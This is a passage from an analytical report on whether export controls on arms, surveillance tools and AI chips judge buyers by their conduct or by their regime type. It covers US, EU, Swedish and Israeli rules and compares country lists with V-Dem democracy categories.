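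The proposals did not become rules. At the end of 2024, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) listed the July 2024 draft at the final-rule stage, along with a separate proposal titled "Crime Controls for Human Rights Concerns on the Commerce Control List". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) included neither in its highlights of the next agenda. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that the department had withdrawn a proposal to change which items it controls for crime control reasons, apparently the second of the two. The July 2024 draft seems never to have been formally withdrawn, but it was still missing from the agenda that the firm summarised in July 2026.

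On the same day in 2024 that the bureau proposed the police controls, it proposed similar controls on sales to foreign military and intelligence bodies. The military and intelligence rule stayed on the agenda in both 2025 and 2026, but the police rule did not. If officials had run out of time, or disliked controls on end users in general, both drafts should have been affected.

In an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, some members of Congress asked the administration to finally use the 2022 power and objected that the draft's country lists had "omitted numerous repressive regimes".

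### Human rights grounds in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security made little new use of human rights grounds in these two years, at least in public. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts 142 additions to the Entity List. The report's examples are companies that helped develop high-performance computing, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons, or that helped Iran obtain drones. Its review of the year doesn't mention human rights.

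Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau added nobody to the list on any ground in the first half of 2026, so the absence of human rights additions is weak evidence about human rights in particular. Officials may also have refused licences on human rights grounds without outsiders knowing, since the bureau doesn't publish its reasons for individual decisions.

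They did repeal one rule with a human rights purpose. In April 2024 the Biden administration had tightened controls on civilian firearms, with aims that included "advancing human rights", according to the abstract on Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page. Under that rule, officials would by default deny licences for exports to 36 countries they considered high-risk. The list included Vietnam and Laos, which are one-party states, as well as Jamaica and Panama, which hold free elections. Officials were trying to predict where guns would end up, and gangs and smugglers can operate in democracies too.

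The Trump administration rescinded most of the Biden-era firearms rule in September 2025. In *Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the decision was needed to let American manufacturers compete abroad. It added in its annual report that the old rule had brought "no benefit to U.S. national security". The bureau was there judging the rule by its effect on security, though the rule had partly served another purpose.

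The older law is still in force. The repeal left the crime control rule's human rights test in place, and a listing stands until the committee votes unanimously to remove or change it. Licences for listed companies also became rare. By the bureau's count, it granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration, most of them for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC.

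In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered many subsidiaries of the surveillance firms. But it suspended the rule within two months in response to trade negotiations with China and moved the effective date to November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

The easing of controls on Syria came closest in this period to rewarding a change of regime. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in late 2024, the Trump administration relaxed many controls, and in September 2025 the bureau began to presume approval for some civilian exports, including telecommunications equipment. The bureau said its aim was stabilisation and economic recovery. A status test would have given it no reason to relax controls, because Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had come to power by leading the rebels, not through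 a popular election.

### Arms and surveillance tools in Europe

Democracy has a similar place in European Union law as in the American statute. The Treaty on European Union lists it among the principles that guide the Union's foreign relations, while the rules for licensing officers cover more specific matters.

The main EU text on arms exports is Common Position 2008/944, which sets eight criteria for national governments to apply. Under the second, on human rights, governments must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment for internal repression, which includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. They must also take special care with countries where United Nations, European Union or Council of Europe bodies have established serious human rights violations. The refusal rule is a conduct test, and the duty of care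 takes the state's record into account, much as the American rule did before 2020. The sixth criterion is an alignment test, under which governments consider the buyer country's international behaviour, including the nature of its alliances. None of the eight criteria requires free elections, but individual governments can go further, and Sweden has made the recipient's democratic status a condition in its own arms export rules.

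For dual-use goods, the European Union adopted Regulation 2021/821 after a decade of stories about European spyware in the hands of Arab security services. Most export controls work from a list of items, and software changes faster than a list. Article 5 therefore contains a catch-all, a rule that can require a licence for an item on no list. It works like this:

1. The item must be a cyber-surveillance item, which means that someone specially designed it for covert surveillance of people, through data from information and telecommunication systems.
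2. A national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter then needs a licence.
3. If the exporter's own checks reveal such an intended use first, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

This test is based entirely on conduct. The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines mostly explain to exporters how to tell whether a product falls under the definition and what warning signs to look for in a buyer. They discuss face and emotion recognition as technologies that might meet the definition.

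The definition is also the catch-all's main weakness on AI, because general-purpose chips are not specially designed for covert surveillance. A European exporter could therefore supply the processors for a surveillance centre without triggering Article 5, unless some other control applied. For items already on the EU's control list, governments must consider the arms criteria when they decide on a licence, so human rights can still affect those decisions. The regulation also requires the Commission to report each year on applications for cyber-surveillance items, their destinations and the decisions taken, which is close to what Brody wanted from Washington.

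### Chip equipment and a voluntary code

Europe's most important AI-related control covers chipmaking machines. As CSIS explains, Article 9 of the same EU regulation lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security or for "human rights considerations". The Netherlands invoked this article in June 2023, when it began to require licences for advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government justified the measure on security grounds, including the risk that Dutch machines would contribute to advanced weapons. It could have made a human rights case, since the companies in Xinjiang's surveillance system need chips.

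Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment in the same year, under a 1949 foreign trade law. Neither government's measure names a regime type, or even China. Both followed American pressure to keep such machines out of Chinese factories, so the neutral wording is a poor guide to the motive. That motive was military power, the same reason Washington gave for its own chip controls.

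The broadest agreement on human rights in export controls is the code of conduct of the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the United States and about two dozen other governments endorsed in March 2023 at the second Summit for Democracy. They committed to consider human rights when reviewing exports of dual-use items that buyers could misuse for serious violations or abuses, and to share information about such risks. The code is voluntary, and each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

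The signatories agreed on a standard about misuse, which applies equally to sales to democracies and to autocracies. They did not adopt a status test, although this was the most likely place for one. Washington had convened the summit to rally democracies against authoritarian governments, and the subject was technology that such governments use to stay in power.

### Why the texts judge conduct

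The drafters of these rules did not publish their reasons for leaving out regime type, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but some of the likely reasons are practical. A licensing officer can gather evidence about what a particular police force does with its cameras, and if that evidence leads to a refusal, the exporter loses one sale rather than access to a whole country's market. When the bureau asked for views on surveillance exports in 2020, half of the 22 comments favoured controls based on the use and the user over controls on lists of items. Exporters complained that these products are widespread and mostly harmless, and they could similarly argue that most customers in an autocracy are harmless.

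A test based on regime type would also complicate diplomacy. The bureau's annual report describes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as "key military allies" and counts agreements to sell them advanced chips among the year's successes, but under such a test those sales would have needed an exemption. The European Union has had a similar difficulty among its own members, since V-Dem already classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy when the Union adopted the 2021 regulation.

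States also agree more about abuse than about democracy. Most have signed treaties against torture and arbitrary detention, and international bodies investigate breaches, so an exporter that refuses a sale can point to a standard the buyer's own government has accepted. No international body keeps an official register of democracies. A rule about use is probably also easier to defend under World Trade Organization law than a rule about regime type, because that law generally forbids members to discriminate among one another.

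A serious drawback of a conduct test is that someone has to find out what buyers do. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers that fiscal year, nearly all after the goods had shipped. A visiting official can count the servers in a data centre and confirm that they are still there. Finding out whose messages they are processing is much harder, especially where the interior ministry controls which rooms the official may enter.

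## What happened where a buyer's democratic status became a licensing test?

In April 2018 Sweden told its arms export officials to consider how democratic the buyer's state is. In November 2021 Israel seems to have done something similar for spyware, although it never published its criteria. Neither government was thinking about AI, but these are the closest examples of a democratic-status test in practice, and there are few others. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, found that none of the eight democracies that exported the most major arms in 2018–22 had publicly committed to restricting sales by regime type. Israel was one of the eight, and the public learned of its spyware list through a newspaper.

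### How Sweden weighs democracy against defence

The Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2025* (2026) prints the guidelines in full. Respect for human rights and the recipient's democratic status are "key assessment requirements", and "the weaker the democratic status the less scope for granting a licence." Grave deficiencies in democratic status are an obstacle to a licence, as are serious and extensive human rights violations. The World Peace Foundation's *Sweden's proposed "Democracy Criterion" for arms exports*, published shortly before parliament voted, explains that democratic status covers democratic institutions, freedom of expression and respect for basic democratic principles.

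Under the guidelines, a buyer's lack of democracy is an obstacle that other considerations can outweigh. A separate category, the unconditional obstacle, always blocks a new licence. It covers sales that would breach an international agreement, a decision of the UN Security Council or the European Union, or the rules on exports from neutral states in wartime.

To get a licence, an exporter must show that Sweden's armed forces need the sale for their own equipment or expertise, or that there is another security reason for it. The sale must also be compatible with Swedish foreign policy, which depends partly on the buyer's democratic status. According to the Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2018* (2019), the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, the independent agency that handles applications, weighs the defence reasons for a sale against the foreign policy objections and makes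 an overall judgement. If an order would keep a Swedish aircraft factory open, that is a defence reason for allowing it, even if the buyer is an absolute monarchy.

The test barely applies to some buyers. Under the guidelines, there is no foreign policy obstacle to exports to other EU members, including Hungary, which V-Dem classifies as an electoral autocracy and which was Sweden's second-largest arms customer in 2025.

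Outsiders cannot easily check how Sweden weighs a buyer's democratic status. A council with members from every party in parliament can see all the files and discusses sensitive deals before the companies sign them, but its discussions are secret. The government's assessments of individual countries are normally secret too, so Sweden has no public list of which countries count as democracies.

Peace campaigners expected little from the rule. In *NO ABSOLUTE PROHIBITION FOR ARMS TRADE TO NON-DEMOCRACIES* (2017), the Swedish Peace and Arbitration Society said that Sweden had supplied non-democracies with more than 20 billion kronor of military equipment since 2011. Its president asked how anyone could measure the size of an obstacle. According to the World Peace Foundation, the Green Party and the Christian Democrats preferred a complete ban on sales to dictatorships but accepted the wording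 as a compromise.

### Exports before and after 2018

Sweden's official reports list arms exports by country rather than by regime type. The table therefore combines deliveries to seven regular customers that were not democracies for most of the past fifteen years: the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Brunei, Pakistan, Singapore and Thailand. It shows their share of Swedish arms deliveries by value. For the five-year periods, this is their share of deliveries to the 30 largest customers, which receive nearly all the exports.

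| Period | Emirates | Other six | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| 2015–2019 | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| 2020–2024 | 18% | 5% | 24% |
| 2025 | 6% | 4% | 10% |

The rule took effect during the second period, so the clearest comparison is between 2010–2014 and 2020–2024. The share fell from 33 to 24 percent, but this apparent modest success depends heavily on which countries are counted. Thailand alone took 13 percent in the earlier period, largely because of Gripen fighter jets that it ordered and received under civilian governments between two coups. Without Thailand, the share rises from 20 to 22 percent. If the later period also includes Hungary and India, which V-Dem had by then reclassified as autocracies, the later figure returns to a third.

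The steepest fall also came too early for the rule to have caused it. Deliveries to Saudi Arabia dropped from SEK 5.1 billion in 2010–2014 to SEK 0.2 billion in 2015–2019. Sweden delivered a radar aircraft there in 2014, and in 2015 the two governments fell out when Sweden did not renew a military cooperation agreement. New licences for Saudi Arabia were negligible by 2016.

The low share in 2025 is due in large part to European rearmament. Sweden's deliveries to other EU members rose from SEK 4.8 billion in 2023 to SEK 13.1 billion in 2025. The seven non-democracies also bought slightly more, about SEK 2.7 billion in 2025 against SEK 2.4 billion in 2023, but Sweden's total deliveries grew much faster.

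### Radar aircraft for the Emirates

Sweden delivered two airborne radar systems worth over SEK 6 billion (roughly $600 million) to the United Arab Emirates in 2024, according to the Swedish Government's *Strategic Export Controls in 2024* (2025). The deliveries made the UAE, a monarchy without free national elections, Sweden's largest arms customer that year, accounting for about a fifth of Swedish arms exports.

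In 2016 Sweden licensed a $1.3 billion sale of radar aircraft to the Emirates. The sale made up most of the value of Sweden's recent licences for dictatorships. The World Peace Foundation found it especially worrying because the Emirates was then taking part in the air war in Yemen. The aircraft arrived from 2020 onwards, so a large part of the 18 percent in the table comes from decisions officials made before the democracy condition existed.

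The two aircraft delivered in 2024 are a harder case for defenders of the rule, because the Emirates added them to the earlier contract at the end of 2020, more than two years after the condition took effect. But the guidelines say officials should license follow-on deliveries, such as spare parts, special ammunition and other items directly connected to equipment Sweden has already supplied, unless there is an unconditional obstacle. If Sweden approved the original export before 15 April 2018, officials still apply the old guidelines to the follow-ons. The Swedish Government appears to count the two aircraft as follow-ons, in which case the new condition never applied to them.

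This exception covers most of the sensitive trade. In 2025 the inspectorate granted 88 licences for countries outside Sweden's usual circle of partners, and 80 of them involved follow-on deliveries, including all 13 for Gulf monarchies. Follow-on deliveries can be large, as with Thailand's seven licences, which were worth SEK 1.9 billion. The other eight licences were for new business with Turkey, Ukraine, Colombia and Mexico. *Vapen för fred?* (Roble, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, found that Swedish officials often defend exports to authoritarian states by citing this exception and economic and security interests.

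So the rule may have kept Sweden from acquiring new autocratic customers while leaving the old ones in place. The refusal statistics can't confirm this. The inspectorate issued 96 formal denials in 2016–2020 and 24 in 2021–2025, but most of its refusals are informal and come when companies present their marketing plans. A company refused at that stage has little reason to apply. The published counts also omit the reasons for denials, and they include seven since 2016 for Taiwan, a democracy.

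### Turkey, NATO and the 2024 inquiry

Sweden formally refused exports to Turkey 23 times in 2016–2020, more than to any other country. Most of those refusals probably came after Turkey's 2019 offensive in northern Syria. In the next five years Sweden refused Turkey only once, although Turkey had not become more democratic. Sweden had applied to join NATO in 2022 and needed Turkey's consent. That autumn the inspectorate reopened exports to Turkey, explaining that the application strengthened the defence and security reasons for selling to NATO members. The guidelines intend democratic status to be weighed against such reasons, and in this case the reasons for selling outweighed it.

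Sweden joined NATO in March 2024. The government had already set up an inquiry to review the guidelines in light of membership, along with the conditions for international arms cooperation and the rules for subcontractors. The inquiry delivered its report, SOU 2024:77, in December 2024, and consultation closed in March 2025. In its April 2026 report to parliament, the government still described the 2018 guidelines, including the democracy condition, as the ones officials apply.

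In 2018 Sweden also pressed other EU governments to make democratic status a factor in their shared arms criteria, without success.

### Israel's list of 37

*Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) reported that Israel's Ministry of Defense had cut its list of countries approved to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37. The new list, which the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist printed in full, no longer included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco or Mexico. The Indian news site MediaNama reported that Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Hungary and Rwanda were also missing. All eight countries had reportedly used Pegasus, a phone-hacking program from the Israeli company NSO Group.

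The Record's *Israel restricts cyberweapons export list by two-thirds, from 102 to 37 countries* described the remaining countries as proven democracies, which is nearly right. The list included 25 of the 27 EU members and left out Hungary and Poland, which had the most serious disputes with Brussels over the independence of their courts. It also included India, despite its low V-Dem rating. But it left out Taiwan and every country in Latin America and Africa, so a good democratic record was not enough to get a country listed.

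Alignment does not explain the list well either. Israel had established relations with the Emirates and Morocco only a year before, and The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Min. limits countries Israeli cyber companies can sell to post-NSO* pointed out that Israel was dropping new allies. The list is a rare case in which friendly autocracies lost a privilege that more distant democracies kept. But the reason may have been conduct. Earlier that month the United States had put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on the Entity List for supplying governments that spied on journalists and officials. Israel was also trying to calm France over reports that someone had used Pegasus against President Emmanuel Macron. A government that wanted to placate Washington and Paris would drop the states involved in the scandal, which included Mexico, an electoral democracy.

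After the cut, companies could still sell to a country that was not on the list if they got a special licence. Israeli exporters normally need permission to market a controlled product as well as permission to ship it, and the list was probably of countries for which they didn't need the first. The Algemeiner's *Israel Eases Rules on Cyber Weapons Exports Despite Criticism*, based on a 2019 Reuters report, said the ministry had begun to waive the marketing licence for some products and countries. The ministry told Calcalist that it does not specify its export policy.

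Within two weeks Israel added an explicit conduct test. DW's *Israel monitoring cyber exports closer* (2021) reported that governments buying cyber tools would have to promise to use them only against terrorism and serious crime. It said a buyer that broke this promise could lose its licence and have its system shut down. Forrester (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, quoted an appendix stating that criticism of the state is not in itself a terrorist act or serious crime.

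It is unclear whether the shorter list lasted. In November 2025 the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Advances Major Reform to Boost Defense Exports* (2025) announced a plan for a "significantly expanded" list of countries exempt from marketing licences for unclassified products, subject to the minister's final approval. It named no countries and did not mention cyber tools. iHLS's *Substantial Concessions in Israel’s Defense Export Contorls* describes an earlier reform that had brought unclassified cyber products into the simpler procedure, so some of the dropped states could well return by this route. Whether or not they do, the direction of policy has changed, since the 2025 reform aimed to increase sales.

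### Do Western arms sales follow democracy?

Sweden and Israel are only two cases, and in both countries other things changed at the same time as the rule. Statistical studies cover far more sales, but they mostly concern governments that had promised to consider human rights rather than to test a buyer's democratic status.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, studied exports of major weapons from the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. For each exporter, they analysed first whether a country received any arms in a given year (about 1,400 observations per exporter), and then what share of the exporter's total it received (155 to 358 observations). They measured democracy on a scale from −10 to 10 and human rights abuse on a scale from 1 to 5. They controlled for trade, alliances,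 distance, income, armed conflict, military capacity and, for the European exporters, colonial ties.

At the first step, neither democracy nor human rights made a detectable difference for any of the four exporters. Alliances made a detectable difference for three of them, and being an American ally more than tripled the odds of receiving American weapons.

At the second step, the results differed by exporter. A ten-point rise in a buyer's democracy score was associated with a share of French exports about 47 percent smaller, a share of British exports about 36 percent smaller and a share of German exports about 77 percent larger. Democracy had no clear effect on American shares, but each step toward worse abuse was associated with a share about 28 percent larger. These estimates are imprecise, and only the French one is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The German one disappeared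 when Perkins and Neumayer compared the most autocratic buyers with everyone else.

The study suggests that, after accounting for whether a developing country is an ally and a trading partner of the exporter, its democracy score adds little to a prediction of whether it will get arms. The sample leaves out rich democracies, which are among the biggest customers, so the result does not show that most Western weapons go to dictators. The model also holds alliances constant. If a state becomes an ally partly because it is democratic, the estimated effect of the alliance includes some of democracy's effect on sales.

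In an earlier study using a similar two-step method, the political scientist Shannon Blanton found that democracies were more likely to receive American arms after the Cold War and likely to receive more of them, and that abusive governments were less likely to qualify. Perkins and Neumayer suggest two reasons why their results differ from hers, without settling which one mattered. Blanton counted the dollar value of sales agreements, including small arms, while they counted the volume of major weapons delivered. Her models also left out alliances, trade, distance and military capacity.

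Newer studies have not settled it either. *Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (2018) analyses trade between pairs of states over several decades. Until 1973, states with different regimes tended to trade fewer arms with each other. From 1976 to 1991 the difference had no detectable effect, since belonging to the same Cold War bloc mattered more. Alliances tended to increase the amount of trade before 1990 but have had almost no effect since. That fits better with Perkins and Neumayer than it first seems to, because they too found that alliances mostly affected whether a country got arms and not how many. (The network study measures how far apart two regimes are, so two dictatorships count as similar.)

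Sison (2026), in a Princeton thesis on American transfers from 1995 to 2020, compared each recipient with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as geography. The three predictors of transfers across the full sample were political rights, NATO membership and trade with the United States. If that result holds up, regime type matters more to American sales than Perkins and Neumayer concluded.

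### From radar aircraft to AI chips

Sweden is the one government that adopted something like a democratic-status test for weapons exports. The test covers only military equipment, so it would not apply to AI chips, which fall under the EU's dual-use rules. In 2018, the year the test took effect, two large autocracies accounted for the most Swedish dual-use licences, with China first and Russia second. Exports to close partners often need no individual licence, so they are missing from that ranking.

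Existing customers would probably be a problem for chip controls too, but the effect would depend on how officials treated replacements. A radar aircraft flies for decades and needs parts throughout, so an exemption for follow-on orders protects sales to an existing customer for just as long. A data centre operator replaces its chips every few years. If officials treated each new generation as a new sale, a status test would soon apply to existing customers. If they treated it as an upgrade to an approved data centre, as exporters would certainly urge, the exemption could cover most of the trade.

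Chips also differ from arms in who buys them. Sweden licenses arms exports only to governments, government agencies and recipients that a government has authorised, so the regime either is the customer or has authorised the customer. Many chip buyers are private companies, hospitals and universities. Refusing to supply a dictatorship's air force because of the regime makes some sense, but refusing a hospital in the same country for that reason may not.

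Spyware is closer to AI in one respect, since Israel's threat to shut down a misused system is credible only if the seller or its government keeps some control after delivery. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can likewise cut off a customer, but it loses that control once the customer has the model weights.

The biggest difference between Swedish arms exports and American chip exports is market power. If Sweden refuses to sell a radar aircraft, it loses the order, and a rich buyer may still get one elsewhere. The United States has far more control over the supply of the best AI chips, so an American refusal would set the buyer back more. It would also hurt the United States more, because many of the autocracies that want the chips are its military partners, and some, like the Emirates, are also large investors.

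## Do US rules on AI chips sort countries by regime type?

No American chip rule has made free elections, or any other feature of a country's government, a condition for a licence. The rules can still sort countries by regime in practice, because officials apply them through lists of countries, and some of these lists consist almost entirely of democracies. Alliances and the risk of diversion explain most of this pattern, but a few countries are on the restricted lists partly because of how their rulers took or kept power.

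### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. That score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds. Nvidia then made a version with slower data links, the A800, and sold it legally in China.

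The official reasons were about what Chinese buyers would do. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". BIS had concluded that military and intelligence services would use AI to monitor citizens without regard for human rights. The licence requirement nonetheless applied to every buyer in China, including hospitals. In January 2023 BIS extended the requirement to Macau, citing Macau's status as a region of China and the risk that goods would pass from there to the mainland (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023).

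In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about data links, which ended sales of the A800, and added a lower performance threshold for chips with high computing power for their size. It also extended the licence requirement to all countries in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes), except those also in the favoured groups A:5 and A:6. The requirement now covered much of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as Vietnam and Pakistan. It also covered Armenia and Moldova, which V-Dem counts as democracies. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) explains that officials feared Chinese institutions were renting chips in third countries or building data centres there under shell companies.

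Officials would presume approval for most of these new destinations and presume denial for Macau and the D:5 states. Vietnam is a one-party communist state like China, but it isn't in D:5. A Vietnamese hospital could therefore expect a licence for chips that a Chinese hospital could expect to be denied, whereas a status test would have treated the two alike.

### Three tiers in January 2025

With the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and then relaxed it by different amounts for different countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the aim was to have large clusters of chips built in places with "comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse". The rule had three tiers:

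- **Eighteen favoured countries.** BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) names Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based there could buy chips for use there without an individual licence.
- **Most of the world.** Officials would presume approval until a country had received chips with a total processing performance of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, and would then refuse.
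- **Macau and the D:5 states.** Officials would presume denial.

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the national allocation came to roughly 50,000 of them. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count toward it. A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances, but the list of countries that had done so was still empty in late February 2025.

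The middle tier had little to do with regime type, as the three hypothetical buyers from the start of this report show. The allied monarchy and the non-aligned democracy would both have been in it, with the same allocation. The allied democracy might have been in it too, since Poland and Portugal are democracies and NATO members, and neither was among the 18.

The rules for companies included human rights conditions. A company could escape the national limit by becoming a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS had vetted and approved in advance. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), BIS would consider the applicant's security, its ties to foreign militaries and its plans or record on respecting human rights. An approved company also had to ensure that its chips did not support activities that enable human rights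 abuses, and Winter-Levy gives large-scale surveillance as an example. These human rights conditions concerned the company's conduct, and a company from an absolute monarchy could meet them.

The rule did more to keep computing power at home. An American cloud company with validated status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put at most a quarter outside the favoured countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside them.

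Concern about autocracy does appear in the official reasoning. BIS quoted an October 2024 memorandum in which President Joe Biden warned that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and undermine democratic institutions. Winter-Levy writes that officials wanted to prevent American companies from moving computing power offshore to "nondemocratic, nonallied states". But the rule did not closely follow either democracy or alliance, since it capped chip sales to Switzerland, a democracy, and to Turkey, an ally.

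### Non-enforcement, and then the H200

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the tiers. It said the tiers would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving those countries second-tier status. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the change as a move toward more tailored controls, with new guidance on preventing diversion and misuse.

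For the next year and a half, companies had to work out which older requirements still applied. The headquarters rule for companies from Macau and D:5 states did still apply. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) traces it to November 2023.

Meanwhile, the administration eased the terms for China itself. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The January 2026 rule that followed covers chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials review orders for such chips from buyers in China and Macau case by case, if the seller meets several conditions:

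- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and a few other states.

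The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its reason was to preserve the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in a press release from BIS (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The rule left the presumption of denial in place for the other D:5 states, including Iraq and Lebanon. Both hold multi-party elections, though V-Dem classes them as electoral autocracies. A buyer in China, a closed autocracy, could instead get a case-by-case review for an H200. The rule also treated Chinese companies differently depending on where they wanted the chips, though China's political system was the same. Officials reviewed an application for a data centre in Beijing case by case, but still presumed denial for the same company's data centre in Singapore.

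### Remote access and five new countries

The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the tier system and made two additions. The first is the licence requirement for chips in data centres with customers from Macau and D:5 states. It applies when those customers together get more than 12 million in total processing performance, equal to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres sharing work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading Chinese customers across several linked buildings. Officials review licence applications case by case.

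BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to prevent the companies from training and running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

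The second addition is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that American-owned companies in the five countries don't need the licence as long as someone files monthly reports. It also describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips.

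BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A government can avoid these consequences by policing its chip trade, whether or not it holds elections.

With the worldwide requirement gone, the rule restored the 2023 licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Most countries outside those groups and the five additions no longer need a licence for ordinary purchases of AI chips. Some of the results do not fit a reading of the rule as a defence of democracy. Brazil, where voters removed a sitting president in 2022, needs a licence, but Eswatini does not, although its king appoints the prime minister and parties cannot contest elections.

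### How many democracies are on each list?

The table below compares the main lists with V-Dem's categories for the end of 2025. It combines liberal with electoral democracies and closed with electoral autocracies. The shares of the world's democracies are out of 86, which excludes the United States. Group A:5 has 38 members, including the United Arab Emirates, which BIS added in July 2026. Group D:5 has the 23 members that remained after Cambodia left. Allies here are NATO members and five Asia-Pacific countries with active US defence treaties: Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand.

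| List | Countries | Democracies | Democratic share of the list | Share of the world's democracies | US allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 of January 2025 | 18 | 18 | 100% | 21% | 15 |
| Group A:5 | 38 | 34 | 89% | 40% | 31 |
| Group D:5 | 23 | 1 | 4% | 1% | 0 |
| The five of November 2026 | 5 | 1 to 3 | 20–60% | 1–3% | 1 |

Slightly under half of the world's states are democracies, so chance cannot explain the first three lists. A favoured country is very likely to be a democracy, while an embargoed one is almost certainly not. Cyprus is the only democracy in D:5. Washington began to restrict it in 1987 because the island is divided, but it is also in A:6, which exempts it from the licence requirement for chips. The last row has a range because Indonesia and Malaysia are both close to V-Dem's dividing line. Brazil is a democracy, and Singapore and Thailand are electoral autocracies.

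The fifth column gives much less support to the idea that the lists reward democracy. The list of 18 left out about four-fifths of the world's democracies, including Estonia and Switzerland, which score near the top of V-Dem's liberal index. A:5 leaves out three-fifths. D:5 contains 22 of the world's 92 autocracies, so the other 70 are not under embargo.

Group A:5 has enough members to compare democracy and alliance as explanations for membership. The next table shows what proportion of each type of country is in the group. The totals are approximate because a few states are near V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy.

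| In group A:5 | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| US allies | 29 of about 32 | 2 of about 4 |
| Other states | 5 of about 54 | 2 of about 88 |

Nearly all democracies allied with the United States are in A:5, but few other democracies are. Hungary and Turkey are the two allied autocracies in A:5. Among states without a US alliance, roughly 9 percent of democracies are in A:5, compared with 2 percent of autocracies, but that comparison rests on seven countries.

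Six of those seven countries (Argentina, Austria, India, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland) belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. India joined in December 2017 and entered A:5 eight months later. It has stayed there although V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy, and Hungary has also kept its place. The seventh, the Emirates, is neither a treaty ally nor a Wassenaar member.

The list of 18 is harder to explain. Fifteen are allies, but 19 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States were in the middle tier, so being an ally wasn't enough to make the list. Winter-Levy describes the 18 as close NATO allies, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and partners with key roles in making AI hardware. The last description fits Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and has no defence treaty with Washington, but it doesn't obviously fit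 Ireland.

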